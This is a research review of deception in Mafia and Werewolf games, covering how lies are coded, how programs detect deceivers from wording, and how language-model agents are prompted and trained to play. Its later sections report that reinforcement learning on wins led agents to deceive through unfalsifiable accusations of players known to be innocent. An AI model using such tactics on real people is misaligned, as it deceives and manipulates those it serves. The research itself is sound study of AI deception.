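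|---|---|---|
| Speaking turns | 51.73 | 36.64 |
| Lies | 1.88 | 1.00 |
| Misdirections | 5.18 | 2.39 |

The winners produced about twice as many lies and misdirections as the losers. They also spoke more, so the difference in rates is smaller, with 13.6 deceptive turns per hundred for the winners and 9.3 for the losers. Both rates are below the overall average of 16.49%, which is possible if that figure is the average of each spy's own percentage. A spy who spoke five times and lied twice would then count as much as Player 8.

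These figures do not show that deception won the games. Spies may feel freer to talk when nobody suspects them, and the number of misdirections varied widely even among the winners. Dunbar and colleagues found that players who seemed more dominant lied more, but these players also took more turns and so had more chances to lie. Experienced players took more turns than beginners too, about 52 compared with 40, but experience did not predict how many lies or misdirections they produced.

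Lies are hard to distinguish from misdirection. One of Dunbar and colleagues' examples of a lie is a reply to a villager who puts herself forward as leader because she was on a team that succeeded. Player 8 tells her, "You could have just totally pressed success and are a spy." Player 8 knew that this had not happened, but a spy can let a team succeed, so a strict reader could call the remark misdirection. The slides report no measure of agreement between coders, so it is unclear how often two coders would have made the same choice.

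Coders also have to know who the spies are to identify their lies, and this knowledge may make harmless remarks look like misdirection. "Any vote now is a guess" sounds like misdirection from Boris but ordinary caution from David. Dunbar and colleagues give a deception rate only for spies. A rate for villagers would have shown how often the same coders saw misdirection in remarks by players with nothing to hide.

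### Judging a statement by what the speaker knew

Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, used stricter rules to label the truth of 2,360 of the Werewolf utterances that Lai and colleagues had collected. They first recorded by hand what each player had done during the night. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, then compared each utterance with what the speaker knew at the time. It labelled the utterance true if it agreed with that knowledge, false if it contradicted it, and neutral if that knowledge was not enough to tell.

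This labelling is close to the minimal definition of a lie, a statement the speaker believes is false. A werewolf's claim to be the robber is labelled false even if a swap has secretly given him the robber's card. The seer's report of a card is labelled true even if somebody later moved the card, because the report matches what she saw. A villager's lucky guess is labelled neutral.

Under the rules, every opinion is also labelled neutral, even one meant to mislead. If a werewolf says "Elena is a werewolf" and knows she is not, the label is false, but "I think Elena is a werewolf" is neutral, even though it can do her just as much harm. Questions, orders, hypothetical cases and statements about how someone intends to vote are neutral too.

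An earlier version of *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* shows how much of the game this leaves out. It gives the truth labels for each of the six strategies, based on 819 utterances from Ego4D and 543 from YouTube:

| Strategy | Ego4D: true / false / neutral | YouTube: true / false / neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Identity declaration | 77% / 19% / 4% | 71% / 29% / 0% |
| Evidence | 57% / 12% / 31% | 50% / 30% / 20% |
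| Defence | 29% / 11% / 60% | 36% / 13% / 51% |
| Accusation | 8% / 3% / 89% | 19% / 13% / 68% |

Only three of the 89 accusations in the Ego4D sample were labelled false. Some of the other 86 may also have been insincere, because most accusations are opinions, and the coding rules do not allow an opinion to be labelled false. Truth labels work best for claims about roles and night actions, and worst for accusations, which are the main tool of suspicion-shifting.

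Some of these percentages are also based on very few statements. The YouTube sample had only 42 identity declarations, and 29% of them were false. When Kang and colleagues enlarged that sample to 1,541 utterances, the false share rose to 52%.

The large neutral category also makes it hard to judge how reliable the labels are. People checked a fifth of the Ego4D labels, and 96.6% of the originals agreed with the corrected version. But 84.5% of all the Ego4D labels were neutral, so someone could have matched that many by marking everything neutral. If the checked sample had the same mix, 96.6% agreement corresponds to an alpha of about 0.87, which is still good. The earlier version reported 87.8% agreement on a smaller sample, which corresponds to an alpha of roughly 0.55 to 0.65, depending on how many of the utterances were neutral. In the later check, people revised the model's answers instead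 of coding from scratch, so the test does not meet Hayes and Krippendorff's condition that coders work independently.

Truth labels require more context than strategy labels. Kang and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing the earlier conversation from the input to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model became slightly better at naming strategies, but its accuracy on statements that were actually true or false fell from 39% to 13%. A coder can usually recognise an accusation from the sentence alone, but judging whether "yes" is a lie requires knowing the question, such as "You're claiming not to be a spy?", an example from Dunbar and colleagues.

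The Avalon annotation covers deception as well as persuasion. Untruthful messages from evil players are also labelled as lies of commission, omission or influence. The paper does not define these terms, which come from a popular book on lie detection. In ordinary use, a lie of commission is a false statement, a lie of omission leaves something out, and a lie of influence tries to improve the listener's opinion of the speaker. Good players' messages do not get these labels, so the annotation misses the lies that Merlin tells to stay hidden.

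### The same day under five schemes

The next table applies all these schemes to the invented day of play. Some codings are debatable, particularly where a line fits more than one category. The third column treats every player the same way, although Dunbar and colleagues report deception only for spies. The last column uses role labels, which depend only on the speaker's side.

| Line | Strategy | Truth, lie or misdirection | What the speaker knew | Avalon labels | Role label |
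|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anna suspects quiet Boris | Accusation | Truth | Neutral | Assertion | Honest |
| 2. Elena agrees | Accusation | Truth | Neutral | Agreement | Honest |
| 3. Boris says he is a townsperson | Identity declaration, defence | Lie | False | Assertion; commission | Deceptive |
| 4. Boris says any vote is a guess | Defence | Misdirection | Neutral | Logical deduction; omission | Deceptive |
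| 5. David says they must vote | Call for action | Truth | Neutral | Suggestion | Honest |
| 6. Boris says Elena "just agreed" | Accusation, evidence, call for action | Misdirection | True | Critique; influence | Deceptive |
| 7. Elena says she was sincere | Defence | Truth | True | Appeal or defence | Honest |
| 8. Boris says Elena wants the distraction | Accusation | Misdirection | Neutral | Critique; influence | Deceptive |
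| 9. Clara hides her role and doubts Elena | Identity declaration, accusation | Lie | False | Agreement | Honest |
| 10. David votes for Elena | No strategy | Truth | Neutral | Agreement | Honest |

Two, four or five of the ten lines count as deceptive, depending on the scheme. Only line 3 counts as deceptive under all four schemes that record deception. In line 9 Clara tells the same lie as Boris in almost the same words, but it counts as honest under role labels, and it gets no deception label under the Avalon scheme because she is on the good side.

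Line 6 affects the outcome most because it turns the vote against Elena. Boris knows that both of its factual claims are true, so a study that counted only false statements would miss the most effective deception in the conversation. The coder can label the line as misdirection only by knowing that Boris is mafia and inferring what he is trying to do.

Strategy codes class Anna's sincere suspicion and Boris's invented motive as the same kind of move. This is a weakness for studying lies but can be useful for studying the group, because the other players can't tell the two apart either. Lai and colleagues tried to predict who would vote for whom from the two players' mix of strategies and the voter's starting role. Given one pair of players that ended in a vote and one that did not, their model ranked the right pair higher about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The candidate's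 behaviour mattered more than the voter's, and candidates who offered evidence were less likely to receive a vote. But the codes recorded only how often players used each strategy, and a vote may depend much more on whether an argument was convincing.

Role labels take by far the least work, because anyone can read them off the cards. Two coders would never disagree, so alpha would be 1, but that shows only that the labels are consistent. In the games that Dunbar and colleagues coded, role labels would mark every spy turn as deceptive, although the coders found deception in only about one in six. A program trained on role labels can still help the town, which needs to find Boris whether or not his last sentence was true. Its accuracy measures how well it separates the two sides, which it could do using differences unrelated to lying.

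## Do deceivers' words give them away in games between people?

Role labels let researchers test on a large scale whether deceivers' words give them away. They train a program on everything each player wrote, together with the player's side, so that it learns which wording goes with which side. They then check whether the program rates deceivers as more suspicious than other players in a set of players it has not seen.

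Research on lying outside games supplied a list of differences in wording to look for. *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch, Blandon-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) combined 44 studies in which computers measured the wording of truthful and deceptive accounts. On average, liars wrote less, used more negations and more words for negative emotions, and gave fewer sensory details. The overall effect was small and varied with the liar's motivation, the kind of event and how much the liar and the listener interacted.

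### The Mafiascum corpus

The forum Mafiascum, which opened in 2002, has far more text than any laboratory could collect. *The Mafiascum Dataset* (de Ruiter and Kachergis, 2018) covers 685 games from the forum. Each of its 9,676 documents contains everything one player wrote in one game, and the average length is 3,940 words. An in-game day usually lasts two weeks, so players have plenty of time to choose their words.

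De Ruiter and Kachergis discarded whatever each player wrote in the 24 hours up to his last post. A townsperson who has just been voted out often talks freely until the moderator reveals his role, while a mafioso goes quiet to protect his partners. A program could have learned to identify mafiosi by that silence, which begins only after they have stopped trying to survive.

They measured 20 features of each document, 18 of them based on the list by Hauch and colleagues. Six of the 18 differed significantly between the two sides, and only two of those differed in the expected direction: mafiosi wrote shorter sentences and used more third-person pronouns, such as "he" and "they". The other four went the wrong way. Mafiosi used "but", sensory words and quantifiers more often than townspeople did, and "you" less often. (The caption of their results table reverses these directions, but the text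 and the discussion agree with each other.)

All the differences were small. A randomly chosen mafioso uses "but" at a higher rate than a randomly chosen townsperson 54% of the time. De Ruiter and Kachergis suggest that deceivers may be trying to persuade the group rather than talk with it, which would explain why they say "but" and "they" more and "you" less.

### How well a program can rank the players

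De Ruiter and Kachergis then trained a logistic regression, a formula that weights each feature and combines them into a probability that the player is mafia. It used the 20 features and the average of the player's word vectors, which are lists of 300 numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways.

Two measures describe how well the program ranked players it had not seen. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen mafioso a higher score than a randomly chosen townsperson. Average precision measures how many of the players near the top of the ranking are mafia.

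Suppose a program ranks five players from most to least suspicious, and the two mafiosi come first and fourth. The mafioso ranks higher in four of the six possible pairs of a mafioso and a townsperson, so AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Average precision is the mean share of mafia among the players ranked down to and including each mafioso. That share is 1/1 at the first mafioso and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75.

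A random order gives an AUROC of 0.5 and, in a large group, an average precision close to the share of mafiosi. The abstract gives these results:

| Length of document | AUROC | Chance | Average precision | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words or more | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 5,000 words or more | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

The second row's AUROC of 0.68 and average precision of 0.39 are too high. According to the detailed results, those figures are for documents of 5,000 to 6,999 words. For all 2,401 documents of at least 5,000 words, AUROC was 0.65 and average precision 0.34. AUROC rose from 0.55 for documents under 1,000 words to 0.68 for those between 5,000 and 8,999, but fell to about 0.6 for longer ones.

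An AUROC of 0.59 is a real but weak signal. If the scores for mafiosi and townspeople follow bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to about 57% accuracy at telling equal numbers of the two apart. In a five-player game with one mafioso, a town that always removed the player such a program ranked as most likely to be the mafioso would be right about 29% of the time, compared with 20% for a random vote.

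Players' experience may partly explain the weakness. One Mafiascum member found that new players who greeted everybody at the start of a game were more likely to be mafia. De Ruiter and Kachergis could not reproduce this in their corpus, where most players were not new and few opened with a general greeting.

### Three classifiers for short games

Ibraheem and colleagues had much less text to analyze in 2022. They recruited 460 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 44 games with 421 players. Each day's discussion lasted two and a half minutes, and the players who wrote anything averaged about six messages.

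With so few games, they started from two existing language models and trained them further on the transcripts. BERT is a Google model suited to classifying passages, and GPT-2 is an early OpenAI model that writes text. They built three classifiers:

- The standard classifier joins all of one player's messages together, and BERT estimates the probability that the author is mafia. It sees nothing that anyone else wrote. Giving it the whole game instead made the results worse.
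- In utterance classification, BERT reads the conversation up to each message and estimates the probability that a mafioso wrote that message. The player's score is the average over all his messages.
- In utterance generation, GPT-2 learns to predict the next message from the earlier conversation and the role of the writer. To judge a player, the program calculates how probable his actual messages would be if he were mafia and how probable if he were a bystander.

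The third classifier uses Bayes' rule to combine those two probabilities with the share of mafiosi in the game. Suppose a quarter of the players are mafia, so the odds that Boris is one are 1 to 3. If his messages are three times as probable from a mafioso as from a bystander, the odds become 3 to 3, and his estimated chance of being mafia is 50%.

Ibraheem and colleagues trained on 39 games and tested on the remaining five. In those five games, 39 players wrote something, and ten of them were mafiosi. The first two columns below give the average ranks the researchers reported. These ranks appear to count from zero, so each equals the number of players placed above the average mafioso. The last two columns follow from their results.

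| Method | Average rank among all 39 | Average rank within a game | Mafiosi in the top ten | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 on average | 0.50 |
| Standard | 17.9 | 3.0 | 4 | 0.54 |
| Utterance classification | 14.5 | 1.8 | 5 | 0.66 |
| Utterance generation | 11.4 | 2.0 | 5 | 0.76 |

The two classifiers that were given the whole conversation did better than the one that was given a player's words in isolation, which makes sense because a defence or an accusation depends on what came before it. But five games is a very small sample. The better classifiers put only one more mafioso in the top ten than the standard one did, and picking ten names at random would turn up five or more mafiosi about one time in 18. Even if one treats the players as independent, the AUROC of 0.76 is compatible with values from about 0.57 to 0.95.

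By accuracy, the best two classifiers did no better than a program that calls everyone a bystander. Both they and the program labeled 74% of players correctly. The 70.3% accuracy that Ibraheem and colleagues reported in their 2020 abstract is hard to interpret for the same reason. They say that their classifier outperformed human players, but in the 2022 collection, calling everyone a bystander would be right 79% of the time.

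### Why an accusing bystander looked guilty

To see what GPT-2 had learned, Ibraheem and colleagues had it write messages in each role. They picked out four features from these messages and counted them by hand in five of the training games:

| Average per player | Mafiosi | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| References to other players | 2.00 | 1.06 |
| References to others as candidates for removal | 1.30 | 0.65 |
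| Requests for suggestions about whom to remove | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Expressions of confusion | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The average mafioso named other players almost twice as often as the average bystander, but mafiosi also tended to write more. In the whole collection, they wrote 8.9 messages each and bystanders 4.2, including those who stayed silent. If the five games were typical, mafiosi named others more often only because they wrote more.

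In one test game, the GPT-2 classifier gave a bystander the highest probability of being mafia, 0.98, and gave the two real mafiosi 0.93 and 0.78. The bystander had referred to other players four times, twice as candidates for removal, and had never expressed confusion. On the four counts together, this player was closer to the average mafioso than to the average bystander.

The program made this mistake because it was trained on role labels. It learned what mafiosi do more often than bystanders, which in these games was naming people and proposing to remove them. A bystander who is trying hard to find the mafia does this too, so a town that followed the program's ranking would have started by removing one of its most active investigators.

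### Do deceivers write more or less?

Studies disagree about the simplest cue, how much a deceiver writes. De Ruiter and Kachergis describe an experiment, published by Lina Zhou and colleagues in 2004, in which students discussed by email how to survive an imaginary emergency. Some had to persuade their partner of a solution they had been told was wrong, while others argued for their real views. The deceivers wrote more, with a less varied vocabulary. Zhou and Sung (2008) found the opposite in 1,192 Mafia games from a large online Chinese community, each with a single deceiver.

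| Study | Setting | How much deceivers wrote | Their vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email experiment, 2004 | Pairs of students, over several days | More | Less varied |
| Zhou and Sung | Chinese chat games, three minutes per vote | Less | More varied |
| De Ruiter and Kachergis | English forum games, two weeks per day | The same per day, in fewer but longer messages | No difference |
| Ibraheem and colleagues | English chat games, two and a half minutes per day | More | Not reported |
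| Hauch and colleagues | 44 studies of many kinds | Less | Less varied |

The researchers offered several explanations. Zhou and her colleagues pointed out that their deceivers needed arguments to support a false position. De Ruiter and Kachergis added that the deceivers may have had the more interesting task. The Chinese players had chosen to play, so the honest ones probably put more effort into finding deceivers than students who did not know that anyone might deceive them. Zhou and Sung themselves pointed to cultural differences and to differences between email and chat. Any of these explanations could be right, but each came after the results were known.

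The two disagreements between the 2004 and 2008 studies may be a single disagreement. Researchers usually measure variety by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. "Vote for Elena" scores 3/3. If the player writes it twice, the score falls to 3/6. Longer texts repeat more words, so whichever side writes more will tend to have the less varied vocabulary. The meta-analysis does not fit this pattern, since its liars wrote less but still had a less varied vocabulary.

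The pooled result for length has also changed. An earlier analysis of 13 studies, *Linguistic Cues to Deception Assessed by Computer Programs* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2012), found no significant difference in word count.

Fay (2009), in *Linguistic Cues for Deception Detection in Online Mafia Forums*, also objected that Zhou and Sung had used a paired test, which is more sensitive but requires each deceiver to have a natural counterpart. Comparing each deceiver with the honest players in the same game could meet that requirement, so whether the objection is valid depends on how they formed the pairs. Fay's pilot study found no significant difference between deceivers and honest players in any of 24 features, but it covered only one Mafiascum game with three mafiosi. It also counted the moderator, who posts rules and vote counts, as an honest player.

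On Mafiascum, mafiosi posted less often than townspeople but wrote more each time, so comparing only total length may miss a difference in timing. De Ruiter and Kachergis think mafiosi may post less often because they wait to hear a genuine opinion first, fear drawing attention to themselves or dislike playing as mafia. Townspeople can post a thought as soon as they have it, because they do not have to check whether it fits a cover story.

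### What GPT-4 found in the same transcripts

A large language model can read a transcript without special training on the game. Yoo and Kim tested this in *Finding deceivers in social context with large language models* (December 2024). They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, 31 partial transcripts from 15 of the 2022 games, each stopping at the end of the second, third or fourth day. They replaced the players' names with codes, withheld the roles of dead players and asked GPT-4 to name both mafiosi.

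| What GPT-4 received | Named at least one mafioso | Named both |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and votes | 81% (25 of 31) | 19% (6 of 31) |
| Conversation without votes | 65% (20 of 31) | 10% (3 of 31) |
| Votes without conversation | 23% (7 of 31) | 0% |

The middle row matters most for the question of wording. Yoo and Kim report that random guessing finds at least one mafioso 33% of the time, but they drew the guesses from 12 player codes, and the games averaged 9.7 players. With ten players, two random names include a mafioso 38% of the time. This rises to 46% if the guesser rules out two players killed at night, since the mafia chose the victims and had no reason to choose each other. GPT-4 still did better from the conversation alone, but by less than the reported baseline suggests. The 31 transcripts also overlap, since a game that lasted four days appears three times.

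The bottom row is below chance, which probably reflects GPT-4's poor reasoning about votes rather than a lack of information in them. GPT-4 named a mafioso in five more transcripts when it had both the conversation and the votes than when it had the conversation alone.

GPT-4 also did better than the other programs. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, named at least one mafioso in 42% of the transcripts, and a retrained version of the utterance classifier did so in 56%. That classifier was trained on only 23 games.

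Yoo and Kim also asked GPT-4 to name one living player as a suspect and compared its choices with the bystanders' votes. GPT-4 was right 45% of the time and the bystanders 31%. By the end of the second day, both were right a third of the time, so the whole advantage comes from 16 later transcripts. The comparison is also uneven, because GPT-4 chose after seeing how everyone had voted that day. Unlike the players, it had no time limit of two and a half minutes and no mafioso trying to persuade it.

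GPT-4's explanations were less reliable than its answers. In one game it named both mafiosi correctly but treated the player the group had voted out as a bystander, without giving a reason. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and newer ones may interpret these games much better. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao (2026) used the related GPT-4-Turbo on human Mafia transcripts, mainly to compare them with games that language models had played.

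### What else separates the two sides

A program could identify some townspeople from their special roles without detecting any lies. On Epicmafia, another website, a townsperson with a special role often does best to claim it at once, and if nobody objects, the group knows which side he is on. A program that recognises unchallenged claims could clear those players and narrow down the suspects. This is probably a smaller problem on Mafiascum, where players usually do not know which roles are in the game. De Ruiter and Kachergis found no such confirmations in five randomly chosen games, though that is a small sample.

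Replacements are another possible clue to a player's role. When someone drops out of a forum game, a newcomer reads the whole thread and often comments on all of it at once, in a distinctive style. Mafia places averaged 0.35 replacements and town places 0.33. But when de Ruiter and Kachergis removed replaced players' documents, AUROC stayed at about 0.60, so replacements do not explain the result.

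The effect of document length is harder to rule out. Mafiosi wrote about 23% of all the Mafiascum documents but 26% of those with at least 5,000 words, probably again because they tend to survive longer. Survival cannot fully explain the program's success, because the program also beat chance among documents of similar length. In the short games, however, Ibraheem and colleagues' hand counts do not separate what mafiosi say from how long they survive.

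After these corrections, the two sides still have different jobs, which could affect how often players ask questions or sound confused, even when everything they say is true.

Words give deceivers away less in these games than in most research on detecting lies from text. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled 3,653 programs and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when truths and lies are equally common. On the same scale, the Mafiascum program reaches about 57%, or 61% for long documents. Among the pooled programs, large language models, which researchers had mostly prompted without further training, were about one percentage point less accurate than simple statistical methods. Testing a program on a different dataset from the one it learned from lowered accuracy by about five points.

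Some of the higher accuracy figures may come from flaws in the data that Mafia games don't share. In the most widely reused collection of fake reviews, the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a program can succeed by telling the two groups of writers apart. Mafia assigns roles at random, so the same person may be a townsperson in one game and a mafioso in the next. The lower accuracy in Mafia may therefore be closer to how well wording identifies deceivers when the writers are otherwise alike.

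Both Mafia collections are now part of a larger archive that Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026) present in *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*. The archive puts 41 datasets into a common format and marks each text as truthful or deceptive, which will make it easier to test whether a program trained on one kind of lie can recognise another.

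## How is a language model set up and trained to play?

GPT-4 only had to read transcripts and name suspects. To play, a model also needs a program that runs the game, shows it only the information its role allows, and turns its replies into moves.

### One turn, step by step

Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, describe a system that ran about 31,000 eight-player games of Werewolf between models from several companies. If Boris were a werewolf in one of these games, a day would go roughly like this:

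1. The program writes a prompt, which is the text the model receives. It covers Boris's role, the state of the game and what he has to do now, and tells him to put his team's victory before his own survival.
2. The program adds the events that Boris may see. Each event in its log carries a list of the players allowed to see it, so Boris gets his partner's vote from the night and Clara gets the result of her inspection, while David gets neither.
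3. The model writes private reasoning, which the other players never see.
4. The model writes a public message, and the program adds it to every player's log.
5. After the discussion, the program asks each player in turn for a vote.

If the model repeatedly replies in a form the program cannot read, Boris loses his turn. If the log grows too long for the model, the program drops the oldest quarter. In *Werewolf Arena*, Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024) instead had each agent summarise the debate at the end of the round and carry the summary forward. They also shuffled the list of names before each vote, because earlier agents had tended to pick the first or last name.

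### Who speaks next

Turn-taking rules determine whether an accused player can answer before the vote. Boris needed three turns in the invented day of play, but many systems would have given him only one.

The simplest way to decide who speaks when is to fix the order. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) has players speak in the order of their seats, once a day in Werewolf, and then vote simultaneously. Nobody can interrupt, and a player who is accused after speaking cannot deflect the accusation before the vote. If Anna accuses Boris before his turn, he can accuse Elena instead, and she cannot defend herself if she has already spoken. The last speaker can accuse anyone without getting a reply.

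A random order gives this advantage to a different player each day. If everyone speaks once, an accused player has an even chance of speaking after the accuser. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rotate the order and allow two rounds of speeches, so a player accused in the first round can always answer in the second.

It is unclear how much the speaking order affects who wins. In tests with Gemini 3 Pro Preview in all eight seats, the honest side won 72% of 500 games when the program chose the first speaker at random and 61% when the order was fixed. But the fixed-order games also had a different rule for tied votes, which could explain the drop.

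In Werewolf Arena, agents bid for the next turn to speak, from 0 (it would rather listen) to 4 (someone has addressed it directly and it must respond). The highest bidder speaks, and ties are settled by a draw that favours players the last speaker mentioned. This helps deflection, because an accused player can usually answer soon after the accusation. In one game, when the seer exposed a werewolf called Ginger, Ginger and her partner both bid 4, while everyone else bid 0 or 2.

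Agents in Werewolf Arena bid for turns to speak and can bid high as often as they like. *Even More Deception* (2026) kept this rule, so a deceiver can compete for every turn. *WOLF* (2025) uses bids from 0 to 10 and reduces the later influence of players who often bid too high, so an agent that rushes to answer a weak accusation may struggle to get a turn to answer a strong one.

Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, dropped speaking turns. They put one agent, built on Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model, into 21 typed Mafia games with people. The program repeatedly shows the model the chat and asks it to choose between "send" and "wait". If the model chooses "send", the program then asks it for the message. The agent can therefore interrupt an argument between two other players or stay silent after an accusation.

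Two features of this design limit how well the agent can deflect. The program delays each message by one second per word to imitate typing, which comes to about eleven seconds for the agent's average message. If somebody makes a new accusation during that delay, the agent still posts the reply it had already written. The program also prompts the agent to talk more when it has sent less than its share of the messages, and to talk less when it has sent more. This prompting probably explains much of why the agent wrote about as many messages per day as the people did. Kao removed it when reusing the design for games among GPT-4o agents.

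With both bidding and the two-stage design, the agent decides whether to speak before it writes anything. *Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026) reverses this order. Its agent, built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, first drafts several private thoughts about what it might say. The model then scores each thought from 1 to 5 for how useful, timely and risky it would be to express. In an open discussion, the agent speaks if its best thought scores at least 4.0, but it needs at least 4.3 to interrupt when the group expects somebody else to answer. It always replies when someone addresses it, so it cannot stay silent when accused.

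### Three degrees of instruction

The prompt also affects whether an agent lies. Some researchers tell the agent to deceive. Tanaka and colleagues did this for the Possessed, a role on the werewolves' side. They stored in the agent's memory a strategy of falsely claiming to be the seer, and weighted it so heavily that the agent would almost always retrieve it.

Other agents, such as those in Game Arena, are told only to win. Lying is one way to do that, but the model has to arrive at it without being prompted.

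A third group receives only a role and the rules. Eckhaus and colleagues' prompt explains Mafia, states each side's goal and assigns the agent the mafia role, but does not instruct it to lie. The prompt is still not neutral. It describes a sociable character who does not want everyone to "have their eyes on you all the time", which hints that the agent should avoid attention, a useful strategy for a mafia player.

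An agent's false claim to be the seer shows different things under each kind of prompt. If the agent was instructed to make the claim, it shows that the model can carry out a lie, but is little evidence of whether the model would choose to lie. If the agent was instructed only to win, the model chose the lie as a means to somebody else's goal. If the agent was given only a role and the rules, the model worked out that a mafioso should lie, perhaps from the many descriptions of Mafia in its training text.

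A model that rarely lies when given only the rules may still lie fluently when told to. The share of games in which an agent makes false role claims therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so comparing two models requires giving them the same prompt.

### Training a model to play

Unlike prompting, training changes the numbers inside the model. Researchers use two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue the model's training on examples of good play so that it learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model plays, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that earned high rewards.

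Earlier systems often used training only to choose between possible actions. Shibata, Miki and Nakamura (2023), in *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding*, fine-tuned a model to estimate the chance of winning after each possible action. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, had a language model propose several different actions and used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller network to pick one.

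Xu and colleagues wanted to close the gap between how a language model reasons and how it acts. When they asked GPT-4 to play rock-paper-scissors 100 times, it worked out every time that it should choose at random, but still chose rock too often. In Werewolf, their unaided agent tended to kill Player 0 on the first night, which a doctor could learn to prevent. The agent won 70% of its games as a werewolf when the trained network chose among proposals, compared with 61% when the language model chose among the same kind of proposals.

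*A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (2024) describes a similar approach in which Jin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose discussion tactics in One Night Ultimate Werewolf. Newer work trains the language model directly. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single model learns by playing every participant in a conversation.

### Training on wins and losses

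He et al. trained Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on the hidden-role games Werewolf, Undercover and Insider. They used three others, Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon, only for testing. The opponent was Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model.

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on turns from 292 games that GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma had won. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in games where it played one seat, fixed copies of the fine-tuned version were its teammates, and Gemma played the other side. The reward depended only on who won, except for a penalty for unreadable moves.

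The model played each deal of the roles eight times, and the program compared the results:

advantage = (reward in this game − average reward for the deal) / standard deviation of those rewards

If the model wins six of the eight games, its advantage is about +0.58 in each win and −1.73 in each loss. Training makes everything it wrote in the wins more likely and everything it wrote in the losses less likely, and each game with the rarer result has more weight. If it wins all eight, the advantage is zero in every game, and the model learns nothing about winning from that deal.

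The table shows how often each version beat Gemma, with 360 games per column. The playbook is a set of strategies for each game, which GPT-5 wrote after studying the untrained model's play.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Three trained games | Three held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33% | 39% |
| Untrained, with playbook in the prompt | 42% | 43% |
| Fine-tuned | 57% | 40% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 81% | 54% |

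The playbook added about six points on average. Fine-tuning helped only in the games the model had practised, while reinforcement learning improved results in both practised and unpractised games. In the practised games, the final version did better against Gemma than GPT-5-mini did, which won 64% of its games.

The 81% win rate on the trained games is reliable, since a second run reached the same level. The 54% on the held-out games is closer to a best case, because He and colleagues reported the version of the model that did best on those games. The second run had fallen to 38% on them by the same stage of training, slightly below where it started. Ten further runs, which used half as many games per update, averaged 46% at a stage fixed in advance. Training the main run for 240 updates instead of 180 raised its win rate on the trained games to 86% but lowered it on the held-out games to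 45%.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, had much less success with the same kind of reward. In Werewolf, their agent's average reward (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) peaked at about 0.88 and then fell to 0.38. They argue that the final result is too crude a signal because it depends on every remark and vote and on what the other players do. A narrower reward, given to Qwen2.5-7B for identifying each player's side from Avalon transcripts, worked better and raised its accuracy from about 55% to 78%.

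The two studies are compatible. He and colleagues started from a model that had already been trained to imitate winning play, trained it on three games together, and compared eight attempts at the same deal. Any of these choices could have made the signal easier to learn from.

### What changed in the agents' talk

The main change among the honest players was that they coordinated more. Speeches called for a vote against a named player 32% of the time after reinforcement learning, up from 8% after fine-tuning. Seers announced their inspections more often, and villagers more often voted together. In 37 of 60 Werewolf games, every villager voted for the same werewolf on the first day, and the villagers won 36 of those games.

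Some of this coordination was simple copying. In one game, the seer said that two players were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted". The other villagers, including Shirley, repeated the speech word for word, so Shirley spoke of herself in the third person. They voted out a werewolf, but human players might have found the repetition odd.

The deceiving side began to rely more on accusations and less on false statements of fact. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, labelled the speeches with knowledge of every player's role:

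| Share of deceiving-side speeches | Untrained | Fine-tuned | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse a player the speaker knows is innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| State something the speaker knows is false | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Tell a white lie, such as feigned agreement | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

A typical accusation from a spy in Resistance was "Robert's consistent push for himself is very suspicious." Nobody can prove this wrong, as with the complaint about Bianca's casual tone, so these agents would seem to have become more honest if we counted only false statements.

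He et al. conclude that training changed how the agents deceive but not how much. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to judge because one speech can have several labels, so the rows do not add up to a total. The second row also leaves out Undercover, where deceivers often copied the other side's description of a secret word that the deceivers did not have.

### Do these games reward deception?

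The program rewards winning and never gives points for a lie, but a player on the deceiving side usually wins by misleading the others, so training reinforces whatever deception works. He and colleagues acknowledge that games with hidden roles reward deception in this sense. The drop in false statements is consistent with this explanation, because making a claim that another player can disprove is a poor way to win.

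How much training helps also depends on the opponent. Against Gemma, reinforcement learning raised the deceiving side's win rate from 52% to 74% across the six games. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which the agents had never faced, the deceiving side's win rate stayed at 37.5%. The honest side's win rate rose by about 16 points against each opponent. The vote coordination the agents learned apparently works more widely than the deception they learned, which is specific to Gemma.

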